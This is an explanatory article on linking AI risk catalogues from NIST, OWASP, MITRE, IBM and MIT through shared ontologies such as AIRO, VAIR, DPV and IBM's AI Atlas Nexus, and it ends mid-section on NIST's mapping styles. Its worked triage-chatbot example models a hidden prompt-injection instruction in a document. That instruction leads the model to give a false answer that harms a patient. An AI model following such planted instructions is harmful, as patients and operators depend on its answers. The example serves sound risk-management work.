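# Merging AI risk taxonomies into a shared ontology

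## AI risk catalogues and what it means to link them

An AI risk catalogue is a published list of things that can go wrong with AI systems, with a name and a definition for each. Standards bodies, security communities, companies and academic groups publish these catalogues, which include many of the same problems under different names and at different levels of detail. A shared ontology connects the catalogues through a formal description of the kinds of thing they cover (risks, attacks, tests, safeguards) and a record of how entries in one catalogue relate to entries in another.

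The need to link risk catalogues arises in ordinary compliance work. Suppose a company sells a chatbot and files its tests and safeguards under the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue from IBM. It files a test of how often the chatbot makes facts up under the Atlas entry "Hallucination". Then a hospital that may buy the chatbot asks what the company does about "Confabulation", a term with almost the same meaning from a list by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Anyone who knows both lists can match the two entries in a minute, but the hospital has eleven more NIST risks to ask about, and next month a regulator may ask about the risks on a third list.

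Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in IBM's *AI Risk Atlas*. They write that practitioners may want to adopt a new taxonomy but have already sorted their tests and other assets by the old definitions, and nothing connects the two. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe the same problem in auditing. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, written for the auditing firm Eticas, they say that regulators cannot readily compare audits from different providers and that clients cannot judge what coverage they are getting. Both companies have a commercial interest in the problem, since IBM sells governance software and Eticas sells audits, but anyone can confirm the mismatch by comparing two of the lists.

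A word search cannot reliably match risks across catalogues, because people use one name for different risks and different names for one risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) calls these the "jingle jangle fallacies", a term borrowed from psychology. Its example is "privacy", which in one catalogue means that a model may leak sensitive information from its training data, and in another means freedom from government surveillance. A good test for such leaks gives a company no evidence about surveillance.

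### The main catalogues

NIST publishes two quite different catalogues. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume usually called the Generative AI Profile, defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, ranging from easier access to information about chemical and nuclear weapons to the environmental cost of training models. The profile is voluntary. NIST named each risk after its outcome, its object or its source, so the list follows no single principle. "Data Privacy" names something at stake, "Confabulation" names a behaviour of the model, and "Value Chain and Component Integration" names a source of risk.

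The other NIST catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems. It divides AI systems into predictive and generative ones, then sorts the attacks mainly by what the attacker violates: the system's availability, its integrity, someone's privacy, or the limits on its use. Supply chain attacks form a fifth class. Each attack has a code in the index. Prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that makes a language model depart from its instructions, is NISTAML.018. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on agentic systems, which plan and take actions through software tools, and has a separate index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". Comments are open until 18 December 2026, so the March 2025 edition is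 still the latest final version.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community of security practitioners best known for its top-ten lists. Several cover AI, including one for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and one for AI agents. OWASP (2026) published the current LLM list on 3 August for developers, architects and security teams. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, as before, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means that an AI system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. OWASP (2026) says it checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. The list for agents came out in December 2025, although its title is dated 2026. Its ten entries include the hijacking of an agent's behaviour, the misuse of its tools and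 the abuse of its identity and privileges (OWASP, 2025).

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS follows the structure of MITRE's older ATT&CK, which covers attacks on conventional computer networks. Both group techniques by tactic, which is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as getting data out.

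The IBM Atlas has a broader scope. Bagehorn and colleagues group its risks by whether they originate in a model's inputs, inference or outputs, or in non-technical matters such as governance. They divide these groups into "dimensions" such as fairness or robustness. IBM wanted a vocabulary for talking with firms about which risks matter for a given use. Eticas, another company, designed its taxonomy for auditing. Its ten categories contain 70 active subcategories, each intended to be narrow enough for an auditor to turn into a test.

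The MIT AI Risk Repository is compiled from existing catalogues of AI risks. Slattery and colleagues searched the literature systematically, added documents that experts recommended, and extracted 1,725 entries from 74 documents. They classified the entries by cause (a human or an AI, on purpose or not, before or after deployment) and by the domain of the harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists seven domains and 24 subdomains. Some of the 1,725 entries overlap, because they include broad headings such as "Privacy risks" as well as narrower entries that other documents place under such headings, and the same danger can be entered from several documents. Slattery and colleagues in one place call the entries "distinct risks", which seems too strong.

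Yi Zeng and colleagues built the AIR 2024 catalogue from the risks that government regulations and company policies address. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that it contains 314 risk types. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, defines a set of hazards for AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. Each hazard is a kind of harmful response that a prompt might draw out, such as help with a violent crime or encouragement of self-harm.

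| Catalogue | Published by | Purpose | Unit listed | Organising principle | Size | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | NIST | Voluntary risk management for generative AI | Risk, named by outcome, object or source | Flat list | 12 risks | July 2024 |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Vassilev and colleagues for NIST | Common language for attacks and defences | Attack | Type of AI system, then what the attacker violates | 23 attacks in 5 classes | March 2025; draft successor November 2026 |
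| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | Priorities for people who build and secure applications | Attacks, weaknesses and harms together | Ranking | 10 | August 2026 |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | The same, for AI agents | Mostly attacks and weaknesses | Top-ten list | 10 | December 2025, titled 2026 |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Describing how attackers proceed | Attack technique | Attacker's tactic | Grows with each release | Rolling releases |
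| AI Risk Atlas | Bagehorn and colleagues for IBM | Choosing the risks relevant to a business use | Risk | Where the risk originates | 4 categories, each with several dimensions | Paper of March 2025 |
| Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy | Galdon Clavell and colleagues for Eticas | Auditing | Risk narrow enough to test | Subject area | 70 subcategories in 10 categories | Version 3.0.0, July 2026 |
| AI Risk Repository | Slattery and colleagues at MIT | Survey of the whole field | Entry from another catalogue | Cause, and domain of harm | 1,725 entries from 74 documents | December 2025 |
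| AIR 2024 | Zeng and colleagues | Comparing laws and company policies | Policy violation | Four-level hierarchy | 314 risk types | 2024 |
| AILuminate hazards | MLCommons | Scoring chatbots' responses | Harmful kind of response | Physical, non-physical and contextual hazards | 12 in version 1.0 | Version 1.0, December 2024 |

A catalogue's size is a poor guide to how much it covers. OWASP fixes the length of its lists at ten entries, and a single NIST risk can cover dozens of rows in AIR 2024.

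### Why there are so many

All but five of the 74 documents in the MIT repository appeared after 2020. There are so many lists partly because people worked in parallel without knowing of each other, but mostly because the lists serve different purposes for different readers.

Someone who defends a system against attackers needs to know what an attacker does, in what order and with what access, but has no use for an entry on the electricity that training consumes. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Confabulation, one of the twelve risks in NIST's profile, therefore has no place in NIST's attack taxonomy. The two documents serve different purposes, and anyone building an ontology who looked for a counterpart to Confabulation in the attack taxonomy would be looking for something deliberately left out.

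A benchmark builder can only include hazards that show up in a response someone can score. "Environmental Impacts" can't be a category in such a benchmark, because the power used to train a chatbot can't be measured from its replies. A lawyer comparing the rules of several countries wants entries close to the wording of those rules, which is why AIR 2024 has hundreds of entries. A developer with two weeks before a release wants a list of ten risks in order of urgency.

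The catalogues also differ in the evidence they require and the kind of AI they cover. NIST's 2024 profile includes only risks with an existing empirical base and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Other catalogues in the MIT repository are almost entirely about artificial general intelligence. Slattery and colleagues found that 27 of the 74 documents did not explicitly state which type of AI they covered, so a reader has to guess which systems their entries apply to.

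As a result, the catalogues' categories overlap without matching. NIST's "Information Security", for example, covers two risks: that AI makes it easier to attack other computer systems, and that AI systems themselves give attackers more to target. The MIT repository puts attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, and the use of AI for cyberattacks under malicious actors and misuse. OWASP's LLM list covers attacks on applications but hardly covers the use of AI to carry out attacks. A company that has carefully worked through the OWASP list could therefore tell a customer that it has covered "Information Security" in NIST's sense when it has covered only about half of it, and neither could tell from the category names.

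Names are unreliable identifiers even within one catalogue. The NIST attack index lists "Model Poisoning" (tampering with the model itself) under availability, integrity and supply chain, with a different code each time. A program that matched entries by name would merge these three items, which NIST numbers separately. Prompt injection appears under four headings with the same code, so a program that assumed each entry had only one parent heading would mishandle it.

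### The basic terms, on one example

Hallucination and Confabulation are enough to show what the technical vocabulary means.

A taxonomy is a catalogue with a hierarchy of broader and narrower categories. In the IBM Atlas, Hallucination belongs to the dimension Robustness, which belongs to the category of output risks. The OWASP lists and NIST's list of twelve risks have no levels, so by this definition they are catalogues but not taxonomies. NIST suggests in a footnote that its twelve risks could be grouped into technical failures, misuse by humans and effects on society, but Data Privacy then falls into all three groups.

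An ontology here is a formal description of the kinds of thing in a domain, called classes, and the relations that may hold between them. It might define risks, tests and controls (measures that detect, reduce or remove a risk, its source or its effects) as classes, and specify that a test can *test for* a risk and a control can *reduce* one. It might also exclude invalid relations, such as a risk that tests for a control. It need not include any particular risk, such as hallucination. The schema is the part that defines the classes, their attributes and their relations before anyone enters a particular risk.

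Once people start entering particular things, they have a knowledge graph: a database of entities joined by named relations. Its smallest unit is a statement in three parts, a subject, a relation and an object, which is why people call it a triple. The chatbot company's case takes three of them:

```
IBM:Hallucination      belongs to       IBM:Robustness
Test-12                tests for        IBM:Hallucination
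IBM:Hallucination      is related to    NIST:Confabulation
```

With these in the database, a program can answer the hospital's question by following links. It starts at NIST's Confabulation, finds that IBM's Hallucination is related to it, looks for anything that tests for Hallucination, and finds Test-12. It doesn't need to understand either word. The prefixes keep IBM's and NIST's categories as separate entries, each with its own publisher and definition, which a less carefully designed database would combine into a single entry called "hallucination".

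The last of the three triples is a mapping, a recorded statement that a category in one catalogue stands in a named relation to a category in another. "Is related to" is about the weakest relation available, but "is the same as" may be too strong. IBM defines hallucination as content that is inaccurate or untruthful with respect to the model's training data or its input. NIST defines confabulation as confidently stated false content that may mislead users. If the training data contain an error and the model repeats it with confidence, the output fits NIST's definition but, on a strict reading, not IBM's, because it agrees with the training data. A false answer full of hedges can fit IBM's definition but not NIST's, which requires confidence. These differences may not matter for the hospital's purposes, but they could matter to someone who computes error rates under one definition and reports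 them under the other. Choosing the relation is therefore a judgement that somebody has to make and sign, and the more exact relations have standard names and meanings.

A crosswalk is simpler. It is a table that links the items of two or more frameworks, often without saying how they are related. The IBM Atlas page for Hallucination had a very small one when Bagehorn and colleagues reproduced it in 2025. Under "Related Risks" it listed NIST's Confabulation and "Overreliance" from an early edition of OWASP's LLM list (the 2026 list no longer has a category by that name). The page presented both in the same way, although confabulation is something a model does and overreliance is something people do when they trust a model too much. The MIT repository puts false information and overreliance in separate domains. Test-12 measures how often the chatbot is wrong, so the hospital cannot learn from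 it whether nurses would check the chatbot's answers. If a mapping had stated the precise relation between the two risks, the company could have seen from it that Test-12 should not be offered as evidence on overreliance. A crosswalk row that only links the risks does not include that information.

Crosswalks remain popular because they are quick and easy to make, anyone can read them, and they work well enough for finding the right page in an unfamiliar document. Trouble starts when someone treats a link as proof. The Eticas paper comes close to this. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map one risk, the leakage of personal data, to seven outside frameworks, including NIST's profile, the IBM Atlas, AIR 2024 and the EU AI Act. They conclude that "One risk, mapped once, discharges evidence against all seven regimes", though only "at the conceptual level". Yet they record just four of the seven mappings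 as exact matches, and list NIST's Data Privacy as a close one. That is sensible, since NIST's definition also covers unauthorised use of personal data and the re-identification of people in anonymous records, so a leakage test is relevant to only part of the category. The mapping leads the hospital to the test, but a person still has to decide how much of the hospital's question the test answers.

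### Replace, adopt a hub, or link

"Merging" or "harmonising" risk catalogues can mean any of three projects, and arguments about whether it is a good idea often go wrong because the two sides have different projects in mind.

One project is to replace the existing lists with a single list good enough that everybody drops their own. This would be the tidiest result, but it is the least likely. Every organisation would have to relabel the tests and safeguards it has already filed, which is the work Bagehorn and colleagues set out to avoid. The list would also have to serve both the developer who wants ten items and the lawyer who wants three hundred. New lists also keep appearing. The MIT repository has been public since August 2024, and McCarron's *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository* reports that the nine frameworks MIT added in December 2025 all date from 2024 or 2025. IBM wanted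 the Atlas to be a single source of information on the known AI risks, but it is now one of ten entries in a table.

A more modest proposal is to keep the existing catalogues and map them to a hub, which could be one of the catalogues or a new neutral vocabulary. This reduces the number of mappings to write and maintain. Mapping every pair of ten catalogues takes 45 sets of mappings, but using one of the ten as the hub takes only nine. The MIT domain taxonomy already works somewhat like this. Slattery and colleagues placed 1,506 of their 1,725 entries (87%) in it, and the rest either lacked the necessary detail or did not fit their definition of a risk. Eticas uses its own taxonomy as a hub, with mappings to 18 outside frameworks.

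Linking catalogues through a hub loses any distinction that the hub lacks, so the loss of precision depends on which catalogue is the hub. If NIST's twelve risks were the hub, data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, would map to Information Security. So would model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. A company that used the hub to find tests for one attack would also get tests for the other, although the two attacks have almost nothing in common and neither do their defences.

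Linking keeps each catalogue's own names, definitions and codes, and records mappings between catalogues under a common schema. When a new list appears, curators (the people who review and approve entries) add it along with its mappings and leave the older entries unchanged. The drawbacks are that somebody has to write and check all those mappings, and that the database is somewhat untidy because it preserves publishers' disagreements about what a risk is, though that may well be an advantage for an auditor.

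In practice the projects overlap. A linked collection can send most of its mappings through a hub to save work and add direct ones where precision matters. Slattery and colleagues' database keeps the original entries and adds a classification on top, although their stated aim to "harmonize" the existing taxonomies into one resource sounds like replacement. A proposal is a replacement, whatever it is called, if it discards the label that the chatbot company put on Test-12.

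Most existing work relevant to a shared ontology is about linking, and three examples come up repeatedly. AI Atlas Nexus is IBM's open-source system for joining nine risk taxonomies, and their associated tests and controls, in one knowledge graph. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes it under its earlier name. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), published by Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan Pandit and Dave Lewis in 2022, is a schema without its own catalogue. They derived it from the proposed EU AI Act and international risk-management standards, and IBM later drew on it for its definition of a risk. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 outside frameworks, so most of its links run from a vulnerability to a control rather than between different publishers' names for the same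 vulnerability.

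## A common schema for risks, systems and controls

Suppose the hospital buys the chatbot and uses it to decide which patients need help first. An attacker hides an instruction in a document that the chatbot reads, the chatbot gives a false answer, and a patient gets treatment too late. OWASP's list has an entry for the hidden instruction (prompt injection), NIST's has one for the false answer (Confabulation), and a catalogue of harms would have one for the injury to the patient. A database with a single class called "risk" would count this one chain of events as three risks. It would also list a document filter and a nurse's second opinion together as safeguards, without showing that they act at opposite ends of the chain.

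A shared ontology therefore needs a schema that separates causes from effects before anyone maps categories. Otherwise a curator may link an attack to a harm because the two often occur together, and a program can't distinguish that link from one between two names for the same thing. AIRO is a schema of this kind, and IBM built AI Atlas Nexus partly on it. Nexus keeps much of AIRO's vocabulary but in practice loses most of the separation between causes and effects.

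### AIRO, class by class

AIRO has 56 classes, 61 relations between things (called object properties in OWL, the language of the file), and three relations that lead to plain values such as dates. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes one half of AIRO as covering an AI system and how people use it, and the other as covering risk, with a relation called "has risk" joining them. Most definitions in the risk half come from ISO 31073, an international standard for risk management vocabulary. The AI half draws on the EU AI Act and ISO's AI standards.

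An *AI system* is the whole product. The hospital's system is the chatbot, including its language model, its settings and its access to patients' records. A *component* is a working part of the system, and AIRO counts both models and data as components. The distinction is useful because the same language model can be used in hundreds of products. A flaw in the model may affect all of them, but a flaw in how the hospital connected it to patients' records affects only the hospital.

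A *purpose* is what the system is for, such as sorting patients by urgency. It matters because the AI Act regulates many systems according to their use. Golpayegani and colleagues work out whether a system is high-risk under the Act from its domain, purpose and capability, who uses it, and who is subject to it.

On the risk side, the chain starts with a *risk source*, which is anything that can give rise to a risk, alone or together with other things. AIRO has two kinds, threats and hazards, but their definitions are nearly the same, so curators need their own rule for separating them. A common rule in security is to reserve "threat" for deliberate acts. A *vulnerability* is a property of a system or component that makes it susceptible to a risk source. For example, language models can't reliably tell instructions from ordinary text, which makes them susceptible to hidden instructions.

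In AIRO, a *risk* is a state of uncertainty that could lead to harm. Golpayegani and colleagues wrote their own definition because the AI Act and ISO define risk differently. In the chatbot example, the risk is the possibility that the chatbot will give false answers, not a false answer it has already given a patient.

AIRO has two classes for what follows from a risk. A *consequence* is the direct outcome, and an *impact* is what that outcome does to people, groups, society or the environment. Impact is a subclass of consequence, so every impact is also a consequence and one impact can lead to another. A case that Golpayegani and colleagues modelled helps explain why they wanted both classes. Uber used face recognition to check drivers' identities, and a driver whom the system failed to recognise twice in a row lost the contract. For the company this is a fault in a security check, but the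 driver loses a job, and the reported failures involved ethnic minorities in particular. ISO's vocabulary is mainly about an organisation's objectives, so it suits the company's fault better than the harm to the driver, which is what the AI Act addresses.

ISO's definition of a *control* covers measures that act on risks. AIRO extends it to risk sources, consequences and impacts, and has separate relations for detecting, mitigating and eliminating them. It can also record the order in which controls operate and the risk that remains afterwards. The version 1.0 file (Golpayegani, 2023, *AIRO*) oddly omits vulnerability from the classes that a control can act on, although fixing vulnerabilities is a large part of what security teams do.

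### What software can check

AIRO is a file as well as a diagram, and the file's language determines what software can do with it. The basic layer is RDF (Resource Description Framework), a standard format for triples. RDF identifies classes, relations and things by web addresses, so two databases that use the address of AIRO's Risk class refer to the same definition. But RDF alone doesn't limit what people may enter, so a meaningless triple such as "Tuesday mitigates the hospital" is valid.

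OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds formal logical statements about classes and relations. With OWL, Golpayegani and colleagues could state that every threat is a risk source, or that "has consequence" leads from a risk to a consequence. A program called a reasoner then derives new facts from these statements. If a curator enters the hidden instruction as a threat, the reasoner adds that it is a risk source, and a search for risk sources will find it.

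OWL mostly doesn't reject mistakes the way an ordinary database does. Suppose a curator mixes up two columns and enters that the nurse's review *has consequence* late treatment. In AIRO, only risks have consequences, so the reasoner reports no error and infers that the nurse's review is a risk as well as a control. It would find a contradiction only if AIRO also stated that nothing can be both, and version 1.0 has no such statement for any pair of classes. An automatic checker flagged this omission, and Golpayegani and colleagues explain that some classes can share members.

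OWL also treats missing information as unknown, not as false, so a reasoner won't report an error when a risk has no recorded control. People run such checks with another language, SHACL, which describes the pattern that data should follow. Golpayegani and colleagues use it to identify systems that the AI Act prohibits or treats as high-risk.

### Why the lists moved to VAIR

AIRO has classes for hazards and harms but no detailed list of either. Golpayegani and colleagues began in 2021 with the classes and detailed lists in one ontology, which became harder to manage and reuse as the lists grew. While they worked, the EU went through seven versions of the AI Act and ISO kept issuing new standards. The top-level classes barely changed, but new subclasses kept appearing. So the researchers moved the lists into a second vocabulary, VAIR (the Vocabulary of AI Risks), and kept AIRO for the classes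 and relations that had proved stable.

VAIR has 402 classes, most of which are not about risk. It has 118 purposes but only 44 risk sources, 20 controls, five impacts and four consequences, and it has no separate list of risks. The focus on purposes makes sense because VAIR is meant to help identify high-risk systems under the AI Act, and that depends heavily on a system's purpose. Golpayegani and colleagues do not present VAIR as complete, and they argue that many stakeholders would need to be involved in producing an exhaustive, agreed list. VAIR therefore can't replace the NIST or IBM catalogue, and anyone who needs a detailed list of harms has to get it from another source.

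VAIR also uses SKOS, the Simple Knowledge Organization System, a standard for putting thesauri and subject headings on the web. SKOS treats a category as a concept with labels, definitions and links to broader, narrower or related concepts. Listing one concept as narrower than another places it lower in the hierarchy, but doesn't imply that every member of the first belongs to the second, as declaring a subclass does in OWL.

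SKOS suits a heading such as NIST's Data Privacy, which names a topic and has no obvious members. It is also the usual choice for mappings between catalogues. But it has no relations for "exploits" or "mitigates", and a reasoner can derive very little from it.

Golpayegani and colleagues declare each VAIR entry as both a SKOS concept and a class, so a user can refer to the entry directly or create instances of it. For example, in their model of Proctify, an invented tool that watches students during online exams, they enter "Student" as the subject of the system without creating a record for any particular student.

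### A triage chatbot, from cause to control

Vejsbjerg and colleagues demonstrate Nexus with a medical triage chatbot, which assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice based on their medical history. Suppose such a chatbot confidently tells a patient with chest pain that their record shows no heart disease, when in fact it does. The model might have missed a line in a long record, or an attacker might have caused the error. The listing below models both possibilities with AIRO's classes and slightly shortened relation names. In the last block, "belongs to" marks where categories from the catalogues attach and is not an AIRO relation.

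```
THE SYSTEM
Triage chatbot        is a                     AI system
Triage chatbot        has purpose              Sorting patients by urgency
Triage chatbot        has component            Language model
Language model        has vulnerability        Guesses when it misses a fact
Language model        has vulnerability        Follows instructions in documents

THE CAUSES
Long patient record   is a                     Hazard
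Long patient record   exploits vulnerability   Guesses when it misses a fact
Long patient record   is risk source for       False answer
Hidden instruction    is a                     Threat
Hidden instruction    exploits vulnerability   Follows instructions in documents
Hidden instruction    is risk source for       False answer

THE RISK AND ITS EFFECTS
Triage chatbot        has risk                 False answer
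False answer          has consequence          Wrong urgency level
Wrong urgency level   has impact               Patient gets worse
Patient gets worse    has impact on            Patient

THE CONTROLS
Record checker        detects                  False answer
Nurse's review        mitigates                Wrong urgency level

THE CATALOGUES
Hidden instruction    belongs to               OWASP: Prompt injection
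False answer          belongs to               NIST: Confabulation
False answer          belongs to               IBM: Hallucination
```

A program that starts at "Patient gets worse" and follows the relations backwards will reach the false answer and both of its causes, and can list the controls along the way. Here it would find that both controls act only after the model has produced an answer, and that the hospital has no control for either cause. A flat list of risks and safeguards would not have revealed this, because every risk-like item might have had a safeguard listed near it.

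The last block also shows which mappings make sense. NIST's Confabulation and IBM's Hallucination attach at the same point in the chain, so a curator can reasonably ask whether they mean the same thing. The chatbot's answer fits both definitions because it was confident and contradicted the chatbot's own input. OWASP's prompt injection attaches earlier, as a possible cause of confabulation rather than another name for it. A long patient record can cause the same false answer without any attacker.

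Overreliance, the category from an early OWASP list that IBM linked to Hallucination, is harder to place. In this example it would weaken the nurse's review, because a nurse who trusts the chatbot too much will approve its mistakes. Something similar happened with VioGén, a Spanish police system that estimates how likely a victim of gender violence is to be attacked again. Golpayegani and colleagues, who modelled this case too, report that officers could raise the system's score but usually trusted it despite warning signs.

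AIRO has no relation for something that weakens a control. However, its "has vulnerability" relation accepts any subject, so the hospital can enter overreliance as a vulnerability of the nurse's review. If AIRO restricted the relation to AI systems, a reasoner would infer from this entry that the nurse's review is an AI system.

### How AI Atlas Nexus builds on AIRO

AIRO describes a particular system and what could go wrong with it. IBM needed a schema that could also hold whole catalogues, and wrote it in LinkML, the Linked Data Modeling Language. A LinkML schema is a text file in YAML, a simple format of indented names and values. For each class, it lists the fields, which LinkML calls slots, and gives the type of value each field takes, whether the field is required and whether it can hold more than one value.

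LinkML is good at validation, which OWL mostly doesn't do. Software can compare a record with the schema and reject it if a required field is missing or holds the wrong type of value. LinkML does no reasoning itself, but Bagehorn and colleagues note that it makes RDF and OWL versions easy to generate, and a reasoner can use those.

IBM's *ai-risk-ontology* gives short definitions of most of the main classes, and IBM later added incidents.

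| Nexus class | What it holds | Example | Nearest AIRO class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | A published catalogue | IBM AI Risk Atlas | None |
| Risk group | A heading within a catalogue | Robustness | None |
| Risk | An entry in a catalogue | Hallucination | Risk |
| Action | A step to remedy a risk | A measure that NIST recommends | Control |
| Risk control | A measure that changes a risk, such as an automatic detector | A hate-speech detector | Control |
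| Evaluation | A benchmark, metric or question | Test-12, which measures how often the chatbot makes facts up | Control or quality measurement |
| Incident | A case in which a risk came about | The false answer to one patient | None |

Incidents have a closer counterpart in the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), the other model that IBM drew on. A World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group develops DPV and has since incorporated AIRO and VAIR. *Risk Extension* (Esteves, Golpayegani et al., 2025) defines an incident as an event that has occurred and a risk as one that might. It lists eight incident statuses, including "ongoing" and "near miss", and IBM has five with the same names.

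Adding a catalogue to Nexus takes little technical skill. IBM's *Contributing a taxonomy or CoT templates* has a sample risk with four fields. If the hospital wanted to add its own list of risks, an entry could look like this:

```
- id: hospital-wrong-urgency
  name: Wrong urgency level
  description: The chatbot marks an urgent case as routine
  isDefinedByTaxonomy: hospital-risks
```

The identifier is the only required field in a risk record. Contributors put their file in the project's data folder. Mappings to other catalogues go into a separate table, which a script converts to YAML. The project's tools use the schema and the data to produce Python objects for programmers, a graph that anyone can download, and a version in Cypher, a language for working with graph databases. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus* describes the graph and the Cypher version.

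In the demonstration by Vejsbjerg and colleagues, a user enters a description of the triage chatbot and picks a catalogue. A language model then proposes risks from that catalogue, such as Data Privacy, Information Integrity and Confabulation. If the user clicks on Confabulation, Nexus displays its definition, related risks from other catalogues, controls and benchmarks. The chatbot company could answer much of the hospital's original question from this one screen.

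But Nexus would store the hospital's entry, "Wrong urgency level", as a risk, although it is a consequence in AIRO's terms. Nexus treats other catalogue entries the same way. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* shows a session from November 2025 in which the software loaded 556 risks. The first two on screen are an attack on a model, which is a cause, and the environmental impact of AI, which is an effect. The database also includes "Post-deployment" as a risk, with links to 41 risks from the IBM Atlas, although the MIT repository uses that label for *when* a risk arises.

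According to IBM's *Class* page for Risk, the class uses AIRO's web address, so an exported Nexus risk is formally an AIRO risk. A program that relied on AIRO's definition would therefore treat "Post-deployment" as a state of uncertainty that could cause harm. IBM copied the first part of that definition but left out the part about sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity, and a Nexus risk has no slots for these. IBM's full list of classes includes Consequence and Impact, but not risk source or vulnerability.

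This hardly matters for looking things up, since people can read the definitions and ignore a silly result. It matters more for questions about causes. The hospital can use Nexus to find what is related to Confabulation, but not which attacks lead to it, because "related" may mean a cause, an effect, a near-synonym or the time something happens.

### Small or detailed, strict or loose

AIRO is small enough to read in an afternoon. DPV is much larger. W3C's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026) gives a total of 9,982 concepts, although more than half are locations. DPV's risk extension has 565 terms, and its AI extension has 257.

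A small core rarely needs to change, and people with quite different catalogues can accept it. But they have to invent their own names for everything specific. If one hospital enters "Wrong urgency level" and another enters "Mis-triage", a program can learn from AIRO only that both are consequences, and somebody still has to map one to the other.

A detailed vocabulary provides shared names, but it takes more work to maintain and gives curators more chances to disagree. AIRO has four relations between a control and its target: modifies, detects, mitigates and eliminates. Esteves and colleagues list 20 in version 2.1 of DPV's risk extension, including "mitigates", "reduces", "contains" and "remedies". Two careful people could easily choose different relations for the nurse's review, and a search for controls that *reduce* a risk might then miss one that *mitigates* it. Keeping the core in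 AIRO and the lists in VAIR looks better, because a project can adopt the core and choose its own lists. Other researchers have reused AIRO more often than VAIR.

DPV also handles causes and effects differently. AIRO makes misuse a kind of risk, for instance, while DPV lists it among the potential risk sources. Esteves and colleagues argue that source, risk and consequence are roles that an event plays in a particular situation. Their example is human error, which is a source of risk when a developer introduces a bug, a risk when a user might delete important data by accident, and a consequence when someone restores the wrong backup after a data breach. DPV therefore labels each entry with the roles it could play, such as "potential risk source" or "potential consequence", and leaves the choice to whoever describes the actual case.

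The role approach is more convincing for catalogues, because a catalogue entry doesn't yet belong to any case. The triage example requires it too, because if the hospital saves the chatbot's false answer in the patient's record, that answer becomes a risk source for the next system that reads the record. AIRO can represent this only because it doesn't forbid one thing from belonging to two classes.

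The main argument for loose constraints is that they leave room for cases nobody thought of. Golpayegani and colleagues deliberately left the subject of "has risk" open so that people could attach risks to things other than AI systems. Strict constraints catch errors earlier and make answers more reliable, but they can also keep out correct information. Nexus allows each risk at most one risk group. NIST's attack taxonomy puts prompt injection under four headings, so anyone who loaded it into Nexus would have to drop three of them or duplicate the risk. Similarly, IBM applies "has risk control" to models and the adapters that extend them, which leaves no good place for a nurse's review, because that is a control on the whole triage service.

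Nexus defines some other relations too loosely. According to IBM's *Slot* page for "has related risk", systems, actions and evaluations all use this one relation. It therefore doesn't distinguish between Test-12, which *measures* hallucination, a corrective action, which *reduces* it, and the chatbot, which *is prone to* it. A program has to infer the meaning from the class of the thing linked to the risk, which is unreliable if that thing belongs to two classes. Nexus also gives risks a slot for the things they detect, although the same schema reserves detection for controls. This looks like a mistake, and a reasoner using the OWL version would classify any risk with that slot filled in as a control.

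Converting a schema to another modelling language would not solve these problems, because a conversion can at most preserve the distinctions in the original. For example, W3C has published DPV in both SKOS and OWL, as W3C's *DPV v1 Release* records, and lmodel's *DPV* is a LinkML schema generated from the OWL file of DPV's risk extension.

A merged ontology should probably be flexible about how it classifies catalogue entries but strict about what each test or control does. Publishers will keep mixing causes and effects, so curators should be able to load an entry unchanged and label it with one or more roles, as DPV does. A wrong role label makes searches less tidy, but a wrong link between a control and a risk may lead a hospital to believe it has a safeguard when it has none.

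## Recording how two risk categories are related

NIST met the problem of vague links in cybersecurity long before most AI risk catalogues existed. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) complain that many mappings link two items without stating how they are related. In their example, a mapping links one standard's "Identity Governance" control to NIST's "Account Management" control. A reader can't tell whether the two are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other. The reader still has to study both documents, so the mapping only saves time finding the right page.

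The "Related Risks" on IBM's page for Hallucination had the same fault. To avoid this, a curator has to choose from a list of relations with fixed meanings. NIST offers relations from set theory, which describe how much two categories overlap. SKOS, the W3C standard for thesauri, offers relations designed for searching. A separate standard, SSSOM, provides a format for recording the chosen relation and who chose it.

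Scarfone and colleagues also complain that people who make mappings rarely write down what the mappings are for. They recommend documenting who will use a mapping and why, what kinds of items it links, its direction and how complete it is. One sentence can be enough. For the hospital, it might be "Hospital buyers who know NIST's twelve risks need to find the tests that suppliers have filed under the IBM Atlas."

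### NIST's four styles of mapping

NIST calls a set of bare links a *concept crosswalk*. Scarfone and colleagues consider it good enough to point readers to more information, or to serve as a first draft while a group agrees on which pairs to link.

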